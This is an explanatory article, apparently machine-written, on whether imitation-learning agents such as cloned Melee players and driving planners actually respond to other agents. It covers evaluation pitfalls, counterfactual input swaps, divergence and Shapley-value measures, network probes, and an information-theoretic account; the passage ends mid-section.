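# Do imitation-learning agents respond to other agents?

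## What it means for an imitating policy to respond to another agent

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce the behaviour in recorded demonstrations. Engineers use it to build driving planners from logs of human driving and game-playing agents from saved matches. The demonstrators in these recordings were often reacting to someone else. A driver brakes because the car ahead has slowed, and a fighter in a game blocks because the opponent has begun to swing. The recording includes both the action and what prompted it, but an agent can learn to copy the action without learning much about what prompted it. Ordinary training scores are a poor measure of whether the agent has learned that connection.

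A player trained on thousands of matches of a fighting game might dash, jump and string attacks together as a practised human would, but make the same moves in the same order whether its opponent attacks or stands still. The nearest documented case to this hypothetical player is in *Training Super Smash Bros. Melee Agents* (Lee, Hu and Do, 2025), a Stanford course project on a 2001 Nintendo game in which each player tries to knock the other off a stage. The project's trained player landed combos (quick chains of attacks) and then, with nobody attacking it, ran off the left side of the stage and fell without trying to grab the ledge.

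That suggests, but does not show, that the player ignored its opponent. The player could have made full use of the opponent's position and still run off the stage because its 525 training matches included too few examples of getting back. Lee, Hu and Do blame much of the problem on scarce data. Settling the question would require changing only the opponent and seeing whether the player's choices changed too.

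### Behavioural cloning and the Melee players

A policy is a function from observations to a probability distribution over actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the learner's task as approximating the policy of an expert from data about the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to do it. It treats every recorded moment as a labelled example, with what the demonstrator observed as the question and what the demonstrator did as the answer, and it fits a network to those examples much as one would fit an image classifier. For $M$ recorded pairs of observation $s_i$ and action $a_i$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

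$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. If the policy gave probability 0.9 to the button that the human pressed, that moment adds about 0.11 nats to the sum (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). If it gave 0.1, the moment adds about 2.3. With enough data the average is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies with which demonstrators chose each action in each situation.

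This formula has no term for winning. *project nabla* (2022), which describes an earlier player of the same game, notes that after the copying stage the model has not learned which moves are good or bad; that had to come from a later stage of self-play with rewards. The opponent appears in the formula only as part of $s_i$, so using information about the opponent lowers the loss only to the extent that it improves the prediction of the demonstrator's next action.

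*Super Smash Bros. Melee* is a convenient running example because its replay files contain exact numbers, whereas most recordings of human behaviour contain pictures. *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a Leiden master's thesis (Hamelink, 2025), turns each frame of play into 91 features. Each of the two players has 29 features for the game state and 15 for the controller, and the remaining three are the frame index, the stage and the replay's identifier. A transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots, reads 256 consecutive frames (about 4.3 seconds) and predicts the controller inputs on the next frame.

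The network makes its prediction through four action heads, the final parts of the network, which turn its internal representation into action probabilities. One head covers the main stick, which mostly moves the character. Another covers the C-stick, which can trigger attacks, and the other two cover the buttons and the shoulder triggers. Hamelink chained the heads so that each receives the outputs of those before it, which lets a button press fit the angle of a stick. The training loss is the sum of the four heads' cross-entropies against what the human did on the next frame.

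The model card for *MIMIC*, a set of cloned Melee players from April 2026, lists the input in enough detail to count each player's numbers.

| Numbers per frame | The agent | The opponent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, lives, facing, invulnerability, jumps left, on ground or not, shield strength, position | 9 | 9 | |
| Character | 12 | 12 | |
| Current move | 32 | 32 | |
| Controller state on the previous frame | 56 | | |
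| Stage | | | 4 |
| Total | 109 | 53 | 4 |

The other-agent input, the part of the observation that describes the opponent, makes up 53 of the 166 numbers. The agent's own last controller state makes up 56. These counts are a poor guide to influence, but the policy may rely heavily on the controller state, because it can do well on recordings by repeating its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this tendency the copycat problem.

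### Scoring on recordings and scoring in play

Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's predictions on recorded data. The policy predicts an action for a recorded moment, but its prediction doesn't change what happens next in the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions affect what happens next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe this loop for robots, whose actions change both the environment and the observations used for the next decision. Mistakes therefore compound. *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* (2021) explains that after one error, a cloned policy encounters situations outside its training data, where it makes more errors and drifts further away.

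On recordings of Melee matches, Lee, Hu and Do's deeper networks predicted the human's input to within 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) about 80% of the time. In live play, the cloned player won none of its ten matches against the game's built-in computer opponent.

A planner can also earn a good open-loop score without responding to other agents, as driving research shows most plainly. Researchers commonly score planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by the distance between the planned path and the path the human took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) gave a small network data such as the car's own past path and velocity, but no camera or laser-scanner data. It performed about as well as planners that used sensor data, with an average distance error about 20% lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End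 Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a planner given only the car's own status matched leading methods on collision rate too. Neither planner received any data about other agents to respond to. On another benchmark, nuPlan, the planner PDM-Open earned a high open-loop score by following the centre line of a lane while "largely ignoring dynamic agents", in the words of *Driving on Memory* (2026).

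Closed-loop evaluation is better, but tests vary in how interactive they are. Some driving tests run a short simulation in which the planner's car moves but the surrounding traffic does not react to it, while others let the planner's actions affect everything that follows. Even in a fully interactive test, such as a live Melee match, winning does not prove that the agent was responding to its opponent. Lee, Hu and Do call the game's built-in opponent simple and rather deterministic, and a fixed routine might well beat such an opponent. Hamelink's best agent won most of its matches against the strongest built-in opponent, but Hamelink admits that nobody can be sure what the agent was exploiting, because the opponent's program is not public.

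### Four claims in one sentence

The claim that a cloned policy "responds to its opponent" may mean that the policy receives input about the other agent, that it represents this input internally, that the input changes its action probabilities, or that the input changes them in the right direction. Each of these claims presupposes the earlier ones but doesn't guarantee the next, and evidence for an early one is often mistaken for evidence of a later one.

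An imitating policy can be given more or less information about the other agent. An earlier release, *MIMIC Checkpoints (No Opponent Inputs)*, dropped the opponent's buttons and sticks from the input. Its developer wanted to remove a mismatch between training, where the opponents were human, and testing, where they were computer players. The published configuration of the April release also leaves them out but still supplies the opponent's position and current move, so the policy can detect a button press only through the move it triggers.

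A network can receive information without retaining it. For example, 256 frames of input might show that an opponent always attacks after landing from a jump, but the network might keep the opponent's current position and lose this habit. The first layer is unlikely to lose the position. *MIMIC* begins by mapping its 166 input numbers linearly to 512, and even random weights would almost certainly preserve all the information in them. Decoding the opponent's position from a network's internal activations is therefore weak evidence of anything, because it would probably also work at the first layer of an untrained network.

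What the network represents also has to reach the action heads. A head weights some features of the internal representation heavily and others hardly at all, and a feature with no weight has no effect. Suppose the network encodes perfectly well that the opponent has started a punch, and the probability of raising a shield is 0.05. If the probability is also 0.05 when the opponent is idle, and the same holds for every other action and situation, the policy is opponent-blind. Write the observation as $(x, z)$, with $z$ for the other-agent input and $x$ for everything else. A policy is opponent-blind if

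$$\pi(a \mid x, z) = \pi(a \mid x, z')$$

for every action $a$, every $x$, and every pair of possible values $z$ and $z'$.

The requirement that $x$ stay fixed matters because the opponent also affects $x$. When a punch lands, the agent's own damage goes up and its current move becomes a stagger. Against an attacker, an opponent-blind player would therefore repeat itself only until the first hit and then react to its own injuries, whereas the player in the opening illustration seems to repeat itself for the whole match. To a spectator, this could look much like a slightly delayed reaction to the opponent.

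A trained network that receives input about other agents will nearly always change its action probabilities at least slightly when that input changes. A change from 0.050 to 0.051 technically makes the policy responsive but would almost never be noticeable in play, so the size of the change matters too.

A large change in a policy's actions can also be harmful. If the probability of shielding fell from 0.05 to 0.01 whenever the opponent attacked, the policy would depend on its opponent and play worse as a result. Digital Trends' *MIT’s ‘Super Smash Bros. Melee’ AI can beat world’s top-ranked players* reports a similar case, in which a strong Melee AI jumps to its death when its opponent crouches in a corner. If it does not do this against opponents who behave differently, its actions depend on the crouching. That AI learned by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards, so it illustrates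 how a policy can respond badly but is not evidence about cloned policies.

We can judge a shift by two standards, whether the demonstrators shifted the same way and whether it counters what the opponent is doing. The cross-entropy loss measures only agreement with the demonstrators, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that imitation learning does not in general aim to find better strategies than the expert's. The two standards should mostly agree when the demonstrators are skilled and the opponent's style is familiar. They can conflict when the opponent does something that no one in the recordings ever faced.

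Finally, all four claims concern the policy, but what a character does in a match also depends on which buttons the policy can choose and on the code that passes its choices to the game. Eric Gu's Melee player HAL, on which both Hamelink and MIMIC built, had five button classes and none for the trigger press that an air dodge requires, so it could not air dodge however accurately it predicted its opponent's moves. MIMIC added the missing class, but until 13 April 2026 a fault in the code that passes choices to the game silently dropped the press. In those weeks a policy could have given the right action a high probability while its character failed to perform it, and anyone judging from the matches alone would have blamed the policy.

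### Motion predictors as stand-ins for policies

Much of the research on whether learned models use information about other agents concerns models that never act. A motion predictor takes the recent paths of several cars, pedestrians or athletes and forecasts where one or more of them will go. Its training closely resembles cloning, because the recording supplies both the scene and what the person did next, and the loss penalises the difference between the forecast and the recorded path. Driving planners can be even closer to cloning. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* describes open-loop planning as imitation learning with human driving as the ground truth, and the planner outputs a future path, as a motion predictor does.

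The same trained model can serve as a forecast of another agent or as a policy. *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* clones an opponent from records of its states and actions. A second agent then uses the clone to predict the opponent's action and picks its best reply. The clone would be a policy if it were connected to a controller instead.

Still, a predictor's mistakes don't affect the situations it sees next, so its forecasts can't establish how it would perform in closed loop. Traffic forecasts also typically cover several seconds, long enough for other people's movements to matter, whereas Hamelink's player predicts a single frame, a sixtieth of a second ahead. A traffic predictor may therefore benefit more from observing other people.

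A predictor can also use information about other agents that a driver should not act on. If one car follows another and the rear car brakes, that is decent evidence that the front car is slowing down, and a model forecasting the front car does well to use it. The driver of the front car, however, has no reason to brake because the car behind did. So when a predictor's output changes with the other agents in the scene, it may be using them as evidence rather than reacting to them. Findings that predictors neglect other agents carry over to policies more safely. If a predictor gains little accuracy from other agents because the recordings offer little to gain, a policy cloned from the same recordings over a similar time span has the same weak incentive to use them.

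## Testing whether actions depend on the other agent

An experimenter can measure how much a cloned player relies on information about its opponent by training a second player without that information. The experimenter deletes the opponent input from every recorded frame, trains the same network again on what remains, and compares the two players' losses on matches that were not used to train either. Suppose the full player averages 0.50 nats per frame and the player without opponent input averages 0.53. If repeated training runs with different random starting weights vary by much less than 0.03, the full player is almost certainly getting useful information from the opponent input. This supports the claim that the input changes the player's action probabilities and, on the whole, moves them towards what the demonstrators did.

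Equal losses would show much less, because the player denied information about the other agent may have found a substitute for that information. For example, the player's own staggers still reveal that someone has hit it. *CCIL* (2023) found a similar problem in driving. It removed explicit information about the car itself from a policy's input, but one choice of coordinate system still carried that information implicitly, and the policy drove worse with that choice.

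Retraining also produces a new policy, but the question is usually about an existing one. The full player might rely heavily on the opponent's movements while the deprived player relies on its own staggers, and both could still earn the same score. The test therefore measures how much training with the input improves the score, and gives only indirect evidence of how a particular policy uses that input.

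### Changing only the opponent

To test an existing policy, the experimenter keeps its weights fixed and changes only the input describing the other agent. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) runs a similar test on a driving model, holding the observed scene fixed, swapping the language instruction and comparing the manoeuvres. Two of its warnings also apply to swapping opponents. A changed manoeuvre need not be correct, and a model that chooses its output partly at random may change manoeuvre even when the instruction stays the same. Repeating the test with the input unchanged shows how much of the variation is due to chance. For a cloned Melee player, it is easier to read the action probabilities directly than to rely on sampled button presses.

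A test can change the opponent in several ways. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which builds altered versions of traffic scenes, uses a fixed list of changes that includes removing an agent, freezing its position, holding its velocity constant, moving it elsewhere and changing its speed. For example, if a player walks towards its opponent wherever the opponent stands but never reacts to a punch, moving the opponent would change the player's actions, but replacing a punch with an idle stance would not. A single null result therefore doesn't prove that a policy is opponent-blind, and no finite set of tests can. One clear change in the policy's actions on one frame is enough to show that it is not opponent-blind.

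Removing the opponent is the most drastic change and the hardest to do cleanly. A network built for 166 input numbers still needs all of them, so other values must replace the 53 that describe the opponent. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that replacement values carry a signal of their own, as a black patch does in a photograph. If zero means the centre of the stage, setting the opponent's position to zero puts it there instead of removing it. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces one road user at a time with an average or blank entry, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

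The motion predictors that Makansi and colleagues study allow a cleaner deletion because they represent a scene as a graph whose edges connect neighbouring agents. Cutting an edge has the same effect as removing that neighbour from the scene, and these models already handle scenes with different numbers of people. For camera images, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erases the object identified as relevant in the driving model's written reasoning, keeps the record of the car's motion, and runs the model again. A one-on-one fighting game has no natural version without an opponent, since every training match contains one, so it is usually better to swap in an opponent from another recorded moment.

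The difficulty with swaps is that the rest of the observation still reflects the old opponent. If the agent is staggering from a punch and the swap puts an idle opponent on the far side of the stage, the network receives a combination that no recording contains. A large change in its output could then be mostly an effect of the unfamiliar input. The experimenter could avoid this by drawing only opponents that fit the agent's state, but a staggering agent nearly always has an attacker close by, so the opponents would vary very little.

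A test can draw the opponent from the marginal distribution (any opponent in the data) or from the conditional one (only opponents that occur with this $x$). Makansi and colleagues report an argument by Janzing and others for the marginal, which is that dropping a feature is an intervention and should remove its dependence on the other features. The choice matters for judging how large a response is, but not for identifying a strictly opponent-blind policy, whose action probabilities are the same either way.

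Janzing and others also argued that the strength of a feature's influence should be measured by randomising the feature, not by leaving it out. Suppose the opponent's punch and the agent's stagger give the policy the same information. Leaving out the punch may not affect performance, because the stagger remains, even if the policy normally uses both. Randomising the opponent makes the two cues conflict, which exposes the policy's reliance on the punch. Makansi and colleagues tried both methods on basketball data, either cutting a neighbour's edge or replacing the neighbour with random agents from other games, and the results differed only slightly. They compared the methods on only one model and one dataset, but the check is easy enough to repeat elsewhere.

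Policies with memory need more care to test. Hamelink's player reads 256 frames, and swapping the opponent in only the last frame would make the opponent appear to teleport. Swapping it in all 256 fixes that, but the agent's own recorded moves would still be responses to the original opponent. The safest moments to test are the start of a match and long stretches in which the players have kept apart.

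### Measuring the size of the change

The usual measure of how far action probabilities have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p$ for the probabilities before the change and $q$ for those after it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a policy facing an attacker gives shielding a probability of 0.6 and attacking 0.4, and swapping in an idle opponent makes both 0.5. The divergence is

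$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.109 - 0.089 = 0.020 \text{ nats}.$$

This is on the same scale as the training loss. Predicting the policy's actions from the probabilities for the wrong opponent would increase the prediction loss by about 0.02 nats per frame.

Whether 0.02 is a lot depends on where it comes from. Compare two imaginary players.

| | On 99 frames in 100 | On 1 frame in 100 | Average |
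|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Player B | 0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

Player A shifts slightly on every frame, as in the calculation above. Player B does not react on routine frames, but on critical frames its probability of shielding rises from 0.05 to 0.90 when the opponent attacks, a divergence of about 2 nats. Most people would say that only player B defends itself, but the average divergence across all frames does not distinguish the two players.

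The remedy is to report critical frames separately, but the experimenter has to choose them without looking at the policy's response, because choosing the frames with the largest divergence would inflate the result. In a fighting game, the experimenter can use the game's rules, for example by selecting frames on which the opponent's attack will land within a quarter of a second unless the agent prevents it.

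Guo and colleagues describe a similar problem in driving. They wanted to test whether a planner's path stays stable when irrelevant objects are deleted, and also to repair planners by masking such objects. If the same score selects the objects for both purposes, the repair has already masked everything the test would delete, so deleting them changes nothing. One such repair earned a perfect 1.00 on every planner they tried. They replaced this test with others that select objects independently of that score, including one on a benchmark where the status of every object is known by construction.

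For players like Hamelink's, with several chained action heads, the divergence should cover all the heads. A player may respond to an attack by rolling away, which could show up mostly in the stick heads, so measuring only the button head would miss it. The divergence of the whole action equals the divergence at the first head plus the expected divergence at each later head, given the values sampled from the earlier heads.

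The best-known measurement of this kind is "counterfactual policy divergence", which Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, using DeepMind's simulated football. At each step of a two-a-side match, they replaced part of a player's observation, such as an opponent's position, with ten valid alternatives and measured the KL divergence in the player's action distribution. They did this only for players without memory, because a recurrent network retains information from the real past.

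In later work with simulated humanoids, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, got round that restriction by measuring only the first moment of a game, with the network's memory in a random initial state. For an object $b$, which may be the ball, a teammate or an opponent, the definition is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(\pi,b) = \mathbb{E}_{s_b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{b'}\mid s_b}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(s_{b'}))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(s_b))\big)\big]\Big].$$

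Here $s_b$ is a starting state, $s_{b'}$ is the same state with the object moved to a random place on the pitch, and $\phi$ turns a state into what the player observes. The altered case comes first in this version. The order can matter, since player B's 2.0 nats would be about 2.4 if it were reversed.

After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the humanoids' action distributions 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. By the end of training, the ratio had fallen to below 5 for the teammate and about 10 for the opponents. These players learned to run and turn by imitating human motion capture, but they learned football almost entirely through reinforcement learning, so the results show what the method can detect but are not evidence about cloned policies. The measure is also an average, and a randomly placed opponent will often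 be too far away to matter, so a strong reaction to a close tackle would add little to it.

### Whether the change is the right one

A divergence measures how much the action probabilities change but not in which direction, so this test establishes the third of the four claims (that the input changes them) but not the fourth. Testing the fourth requires some account of what the right response would have been.

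*CausalDriveBench* synthesises a reference path for each altered scene in which the car ought to behave differently, then checks the path for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. A model does well if its own path in the altered scene is close to the reference. The weakness is that the reference path is synthetic too. The checks establish that it is possible, but other good drivers might have chosen a different path.

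Guo and colleagues ask only whether the other road user could have affected the car, which is a less demanding standard. They compute this from whether the road user overlaps the car's corridor, how soon the two might collide, and what kind of object it is. If a planner changes its path a good deal when they delete a road user that couldn't have affected the car, it is relying on a spurious cue. On a planner called SparseDrive, road users that could affect the car had on average 9.5 times as much influence as those that couldn't. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as far as a relevant one did. The standard is sometimes a little too strict. A pedestrian standing still beside the road scores zero on both corridor overlap and time to collision, though a careful driver might well slow down for her.

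Ordinary open-loop error would not have shown this. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the influential but irrelevant agents, the standard error measures changed by less than 0.1 metres.

### Giving each agent credit for accuracy

Another approach is to use the recording as the standard and ask how much each agent's presence improves the prediction. Makansi and colleagues do this for motion predictors with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The "players" are the model's $n$ inputs, which form the set $N$, and the winnings $\nu(S)$ are the model's accuracy when only the inputs in a subset $S$ are available. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

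$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\big(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big).$$

In words, it is the improvement from adding input $i$, averaged over all the sets of other inputs that one could add it to.

Suppose a policy's accuracy is 0 with no inputs, 0.8 with only the agent's own past, 0.5 with only the opponent, and 0.9 with both. The opponent adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after the agent's past, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The agent's past gets the other 0.6. But removing the opponent from the complete input would lower accuracy by only 0.1. When inputs overlap, a Shapley value includes part of the credit they share, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the policy would lose without that input.

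A scene with many agents has too many subsets to test them all; 24 agents have more than 16 million. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) therefore uses an approximation that adds agents in randomly sampled orders and averages the improvement each one brings when it is added.

Makansi and colleagues then combine the values into a single "social interaction score" for a model on a dataset. In each scene they take the value of the most influential neighbour, and then they average over scenes:

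$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\,\phi(x_j)\Big],$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours of the person whose path the model is predicting. They take the maximum because most neighbours are irrelevant most of the time, and averaging over them would bury the one who matters. The score still averages over scenes, however, so it can hide rare critical moments just as the mean divergence does.

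A maximum also tends to be positive by chance. If six neighbours are all irrelevant and their measured contributions scatter evenly around zero, at least one will be positive about 98% of the time. As a control, Makansi and colleagues add a random agent, taken from another scene or from another time in the same scene, and measure its contribution. This agent cannot have influenced anyone, so a real neighbour should contribute clearly more. Real neighbours contributed more than random agents on basketball data, but not on the usual traffic and pedestrian datasets. The comparison slightly favours real neighbours, because it uses the largest contribution among several of them but only a single random agent. This bias makes the null result more convincing.

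A positive score well above the control is good evidence that a model uses other agents and that doing so brings it closer to the recorded behaviour. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because there may have been no influence to learn or the model may have failed to learn it. Makansi and colleagues say that only prior knowledge that the influence exists can distinguish the two cases. The output might also change with the neighbours in ways that do not improve accuracy and still score near zero. Because the score keeps only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, neighbours that make the prediction worse do not affect it.

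The insertion test makes that harm visible. Petsiuk and others devised it for image classifiers, adding pixels in order of supposed importance and recording how the output changed. Jost and colleagues add road users instead. They start with an empty road and add agents one at a time, from most to least helpful by Shapley value, measuring the prediction error after each addition. If every agent helped or was harmless, the error would fall and then level off. Jost and colleagues found a U-shaped curve, in which the error falls and then rises again, as expected if some agents mislead the model.

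Three points on the curve are enough for most purposes: no agents, only the helpful agents, and all agents. The net benefit of seeing other road users is the difference between the first and third points, while the difference between the second and third is the harm from seeing the unhelpful ones. A model could show almost no net benefit and still react strongly to other agents, because the benefit and harm can cancel out.

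Some of the dip is an artefact of selection, though, because the experimenter uses the recorded future to pick the helpful agents separately for every scene. Even if each agent's effect on the error were random, keeping only the agents that happened to lower it would probably reduce the overall error. A partial check is to train the model several times from different random seeds and see whether the same agents come out as helpful. If five models' labels were random and independent, with helpful and unhelpful equally likely, all five would agree on about one agent in 16. Agreement well above that suggests that the labels reflect something real in the scene.

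A one-on-one game has only one opponent to insert, but the same methods could still apply to parts of the input about that opponent, such as its position, velocity and current move. The results might show that a player tracks where the opponent is but gains nothing from knowing what the opponent is doing.

### Looking inside the network

None of these tests shows why an agent fails to respond to its opponent. The network may not represent the opponent, or it may represent the opponent in a form that the action heads don't use. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activations to predict something like the opponent's position, help to distinguish these two cases.

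Even an untrained network would probably pass such a test for current position, so a probe needs a harder target and a baseline. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used both in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They divided the area around the car into a grid of 64 cells and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They then trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and reported the difference. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in the humanoid football work. The players' internal state was better than the raw observations for telling who was closest to the ball, but worse for telling whether a teammate had fallen over, apparently because the network had lost some of that information.

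A successful probe supports only the second claim, that the network represents the other agent. To learn whether the representation matters, the experimenter has to change it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does so in a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes read off whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. The experimenter then adds a probe's direction $w$ to the hidden state $h$,

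$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the predicted moves change accordingly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) makes the same shift in networks that simulate video games and measures the effect with KL divergence. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) works the other way round, deleting the probe's direction from a robot policy's activations.

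If pushing the agent's activations along the probe's direction doesn't change its action, the action head may not use information about the opponent, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the probe's own direction changes the probe's reading but doesn't account for how the action head responds. The paper therefore also tests a direction that accounts for that response, and uses random directions as a control. The control is also needed when the action does change, because a hard enough push in any direction will disturb the output.

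Jeon and colleagues applied the method to other vehicles. When they corrected a driving model's wrong internal predictions of other cars, the model's plan for its own car generally became safer. They read that plan with another probe, so the experiment connects two internal representations. A full test of the third claim would also measure the effect on the model's actions. Even that test would show only what the policy does when someone edits its activations. Input swaps can test whether a real opponent ever produces the same change.

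Attention weights, which set how much each part of a transformer's input contributes at a given step, are easy to read but are unreliable evidence that an agent's actions depend on another agent. Jost and colleagues cite work by Jain and Wallace showing that these weights often fail to match other measures of importance. A large weight on the opponent means that information about the opponent is included at that step, but later layers may discard it. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, are little better. Jost and colleagues also cite research finding that many of these maps behave like simple edge detectors and hardly depend on the model's learned weights.

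### Trials in play

Closed-loop trials measure the combined effect of a policy's responses over several seconds. An experimenter might run the same cloned player against a normal opponent and a motionless one, or start the opponent on different sides of the stage. Any two matches will diverge by chance, so each condition needs many runs, and the difference between conditions has to exceed the differences between runs of the same condition.

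Such a match is most informative before first contact. After that, even a player that ignores its opponent will start to behave differently between conditions, because its own damage and staggers differ. A displaced opponent is also a fairer test than a motionless one. Human players seldom stand still for a whole match, so strange behaviour against a motionless opponent may only mean that the recordings contained no examples of one.

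*ChauffeurNet* (2018) ran an early test of this kind on an imitation-trained driver, using 20 simulated scenarios with and without other vehicles and keeping everything else constant. The model behaved correctly in all of them. This is direct evidence for the fourth claim, at least in those scenarios, but the sample is small. A model that failed one scenario in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

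Jeon and colleagues randomly removed vehicles from simulated traffic, which should have made driving easier, but their models drove worse. The models evidently depended on the other vehicles, though not in a useful way. They may also have driven worse partly because the altered scenes were unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues built football set pieces for the same purpose. They gave one player the ball, put two opponents in front of it and placed a teammate to the left or the right. Early in training the player dribbled forward wherever the teammate was, and later it passed according to the teammate's position. In the humanoid version, they counted how often the player kicked the ball towards its teammate's side. The fully trained players did so 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Over the same training, the teammate's influence on the players' action probabilities rose from a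 fortieth of the ball's influence to more than a fifth, so measured sensitivity to the teammate increased greatly while the players came to favour the teammate's side only modestly.

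## The information explanation: attending to others barely improves the training score

Behavioural cloning trains a network to use information about its opponent only when that information helps predict what the demonstrator did next. One explanation of opponent-blind policies is that it usually helps very little. A skilled player's next input depends mostly on the move already under way and the position on the stage, and a driver's depends mostly on the road and the car's speed. Because the training score measures average accuracy across frames, a policy could ignore other agents and still score almost as well as the best possible policy. In its strongest form, this explanation requires no defect in the network or the recordings.

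### The exact cost of ignoring an opponent

Let $A$ be the demonstrator's action, $O$ the other-agent input and $S$ everything else in the observation. An opponent-blind policy $q(a \mid s)$ uses only $S$. With unlimited recordings, its average log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(A\mid S)] = H(A\mid S) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid S)\big)\big].$$

Here $p(a\mid s)$ is how often demonstrators chose action $a$ when the rest of the observation was $s$. The conditional entropy $H(A\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once $S$ is known. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the best opponent-blind policy has a loss of exactly $H(A\mid S)$. By the same argument, the best policy that also uses $O$ has a loss of $H(A\mid S,O)$. The difference is

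$$H(A\mid S) - H(A\mid S,O) = I(A;O\mid S),$$

the conditional mutual information, or how much the opponent input tells about the action once everything else is known.

*On Experiments* (2025) derives the simpler version of this result, without the shared background $S$. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) comes close to proving the converse. It defines the benefit of extra information as the drop in the best achievable loss, and requires that re-describing the predicted variable, without losing anything relevant to the extra information, never increases the benefit. If the variable has three or more possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

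Because the quantity is conditioned on $S$, observing a punch adds little if the agent's own stagger already reveals it. Jiao and colleagues connect the same quantity to Granger causality, a test from economics in which one series counts as influencing another if its past improves predictions that already use everything else. Despite its name, Granger causality measures predictive value and doesn't show that one agent is reacting to another.

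Suppose the opponent matters on 5% of frames, and that taking it into account improves the prediction by an average of 1 nat on those frames. Ignoring the opponent then adds $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ nats per frame to the training loss. One nat is a lot of information about a single action, equivalent to narrowing about 2.7 equally likely actions down to one. (For a choice between shielding and not shielding, the average improvement can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats.) Yet if the best possible policy scores 0.50, one that ignores the opponent scores 0.55. Nobody knows the best possible score for predicting human players, so an engineer who sees 0.55 can't tell whether the network is ignoring the opponent or the humans are hard to predict.

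### How the best opponent-blind policy plays

The best policy without opponent input averages the demonstrators' behaviour over the opponents they might have been facing:

$$p(a\mid s) = \sum_o p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o).$$

On a routine frame, the demonstrators' action probabilities are the same for every opponent, so averaging changes nothing and the policy can dash, jump and finish combos exactly as the humans did. Averaging matters only on critical frames. Suppose that on those frames the opponent attacks 30% of the time, and demonstrators shield with probability 0.90 if an attack is coming and 0.05 if not.

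| On critical frames | Demonstrators shield | Best opponent-blind policy shields |
|---|---|---|
| Attack coming (30%) | 0.90 | 0.305 |
| No attack coming (70%) | 0.05 | 0.305 |
| Overall | 0.305 | 0.305 |

The policy shields about a third as often as it should when under attack and six times as often as it should otherwise. Its overall shielding rate is exactly right, so counting its shields would not reveal the error. In this example, ignoring the opponent input raises the training loss by 0.38 nats on each critical frame. If 5% of frames are critical, the average increase is about 0.019 nats per frame.

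Play can look even worse if the policy always takes its most probable action instead of sampling. It would then never shield on these frames, because its 30.5% probability of shielding is below 50%. That average also reflects the opponents in the recordings. Against someone who attacks on 90% of critical frames, the same demonstrators would shield about 82% of the time, but the blind policy would stay at 30.5%.

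But that base rate can vary with the agent's own state. If the agent has just taken damage, an opponent is probably close and attacking, so the average is closer to what demonstrators do under attack.

A driving planner that outputs one path and learns from squared distance averages paths instead of probabilities. Suppose recorded drivers swerved left around cars pulling out from the right, and right around cars pulling out from the left. A planner without input about those cars would minimize its squared error by driving straight on, which none of the drivers did. Lacking that input raises its error by the extra variance left unexplained, rather than by the mutual information.

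### What neighbours are worth in real recordings

The best-known evidence on whether other agents add so little comes from models that forecast motion but never act, which Makansi and colleagues examined.

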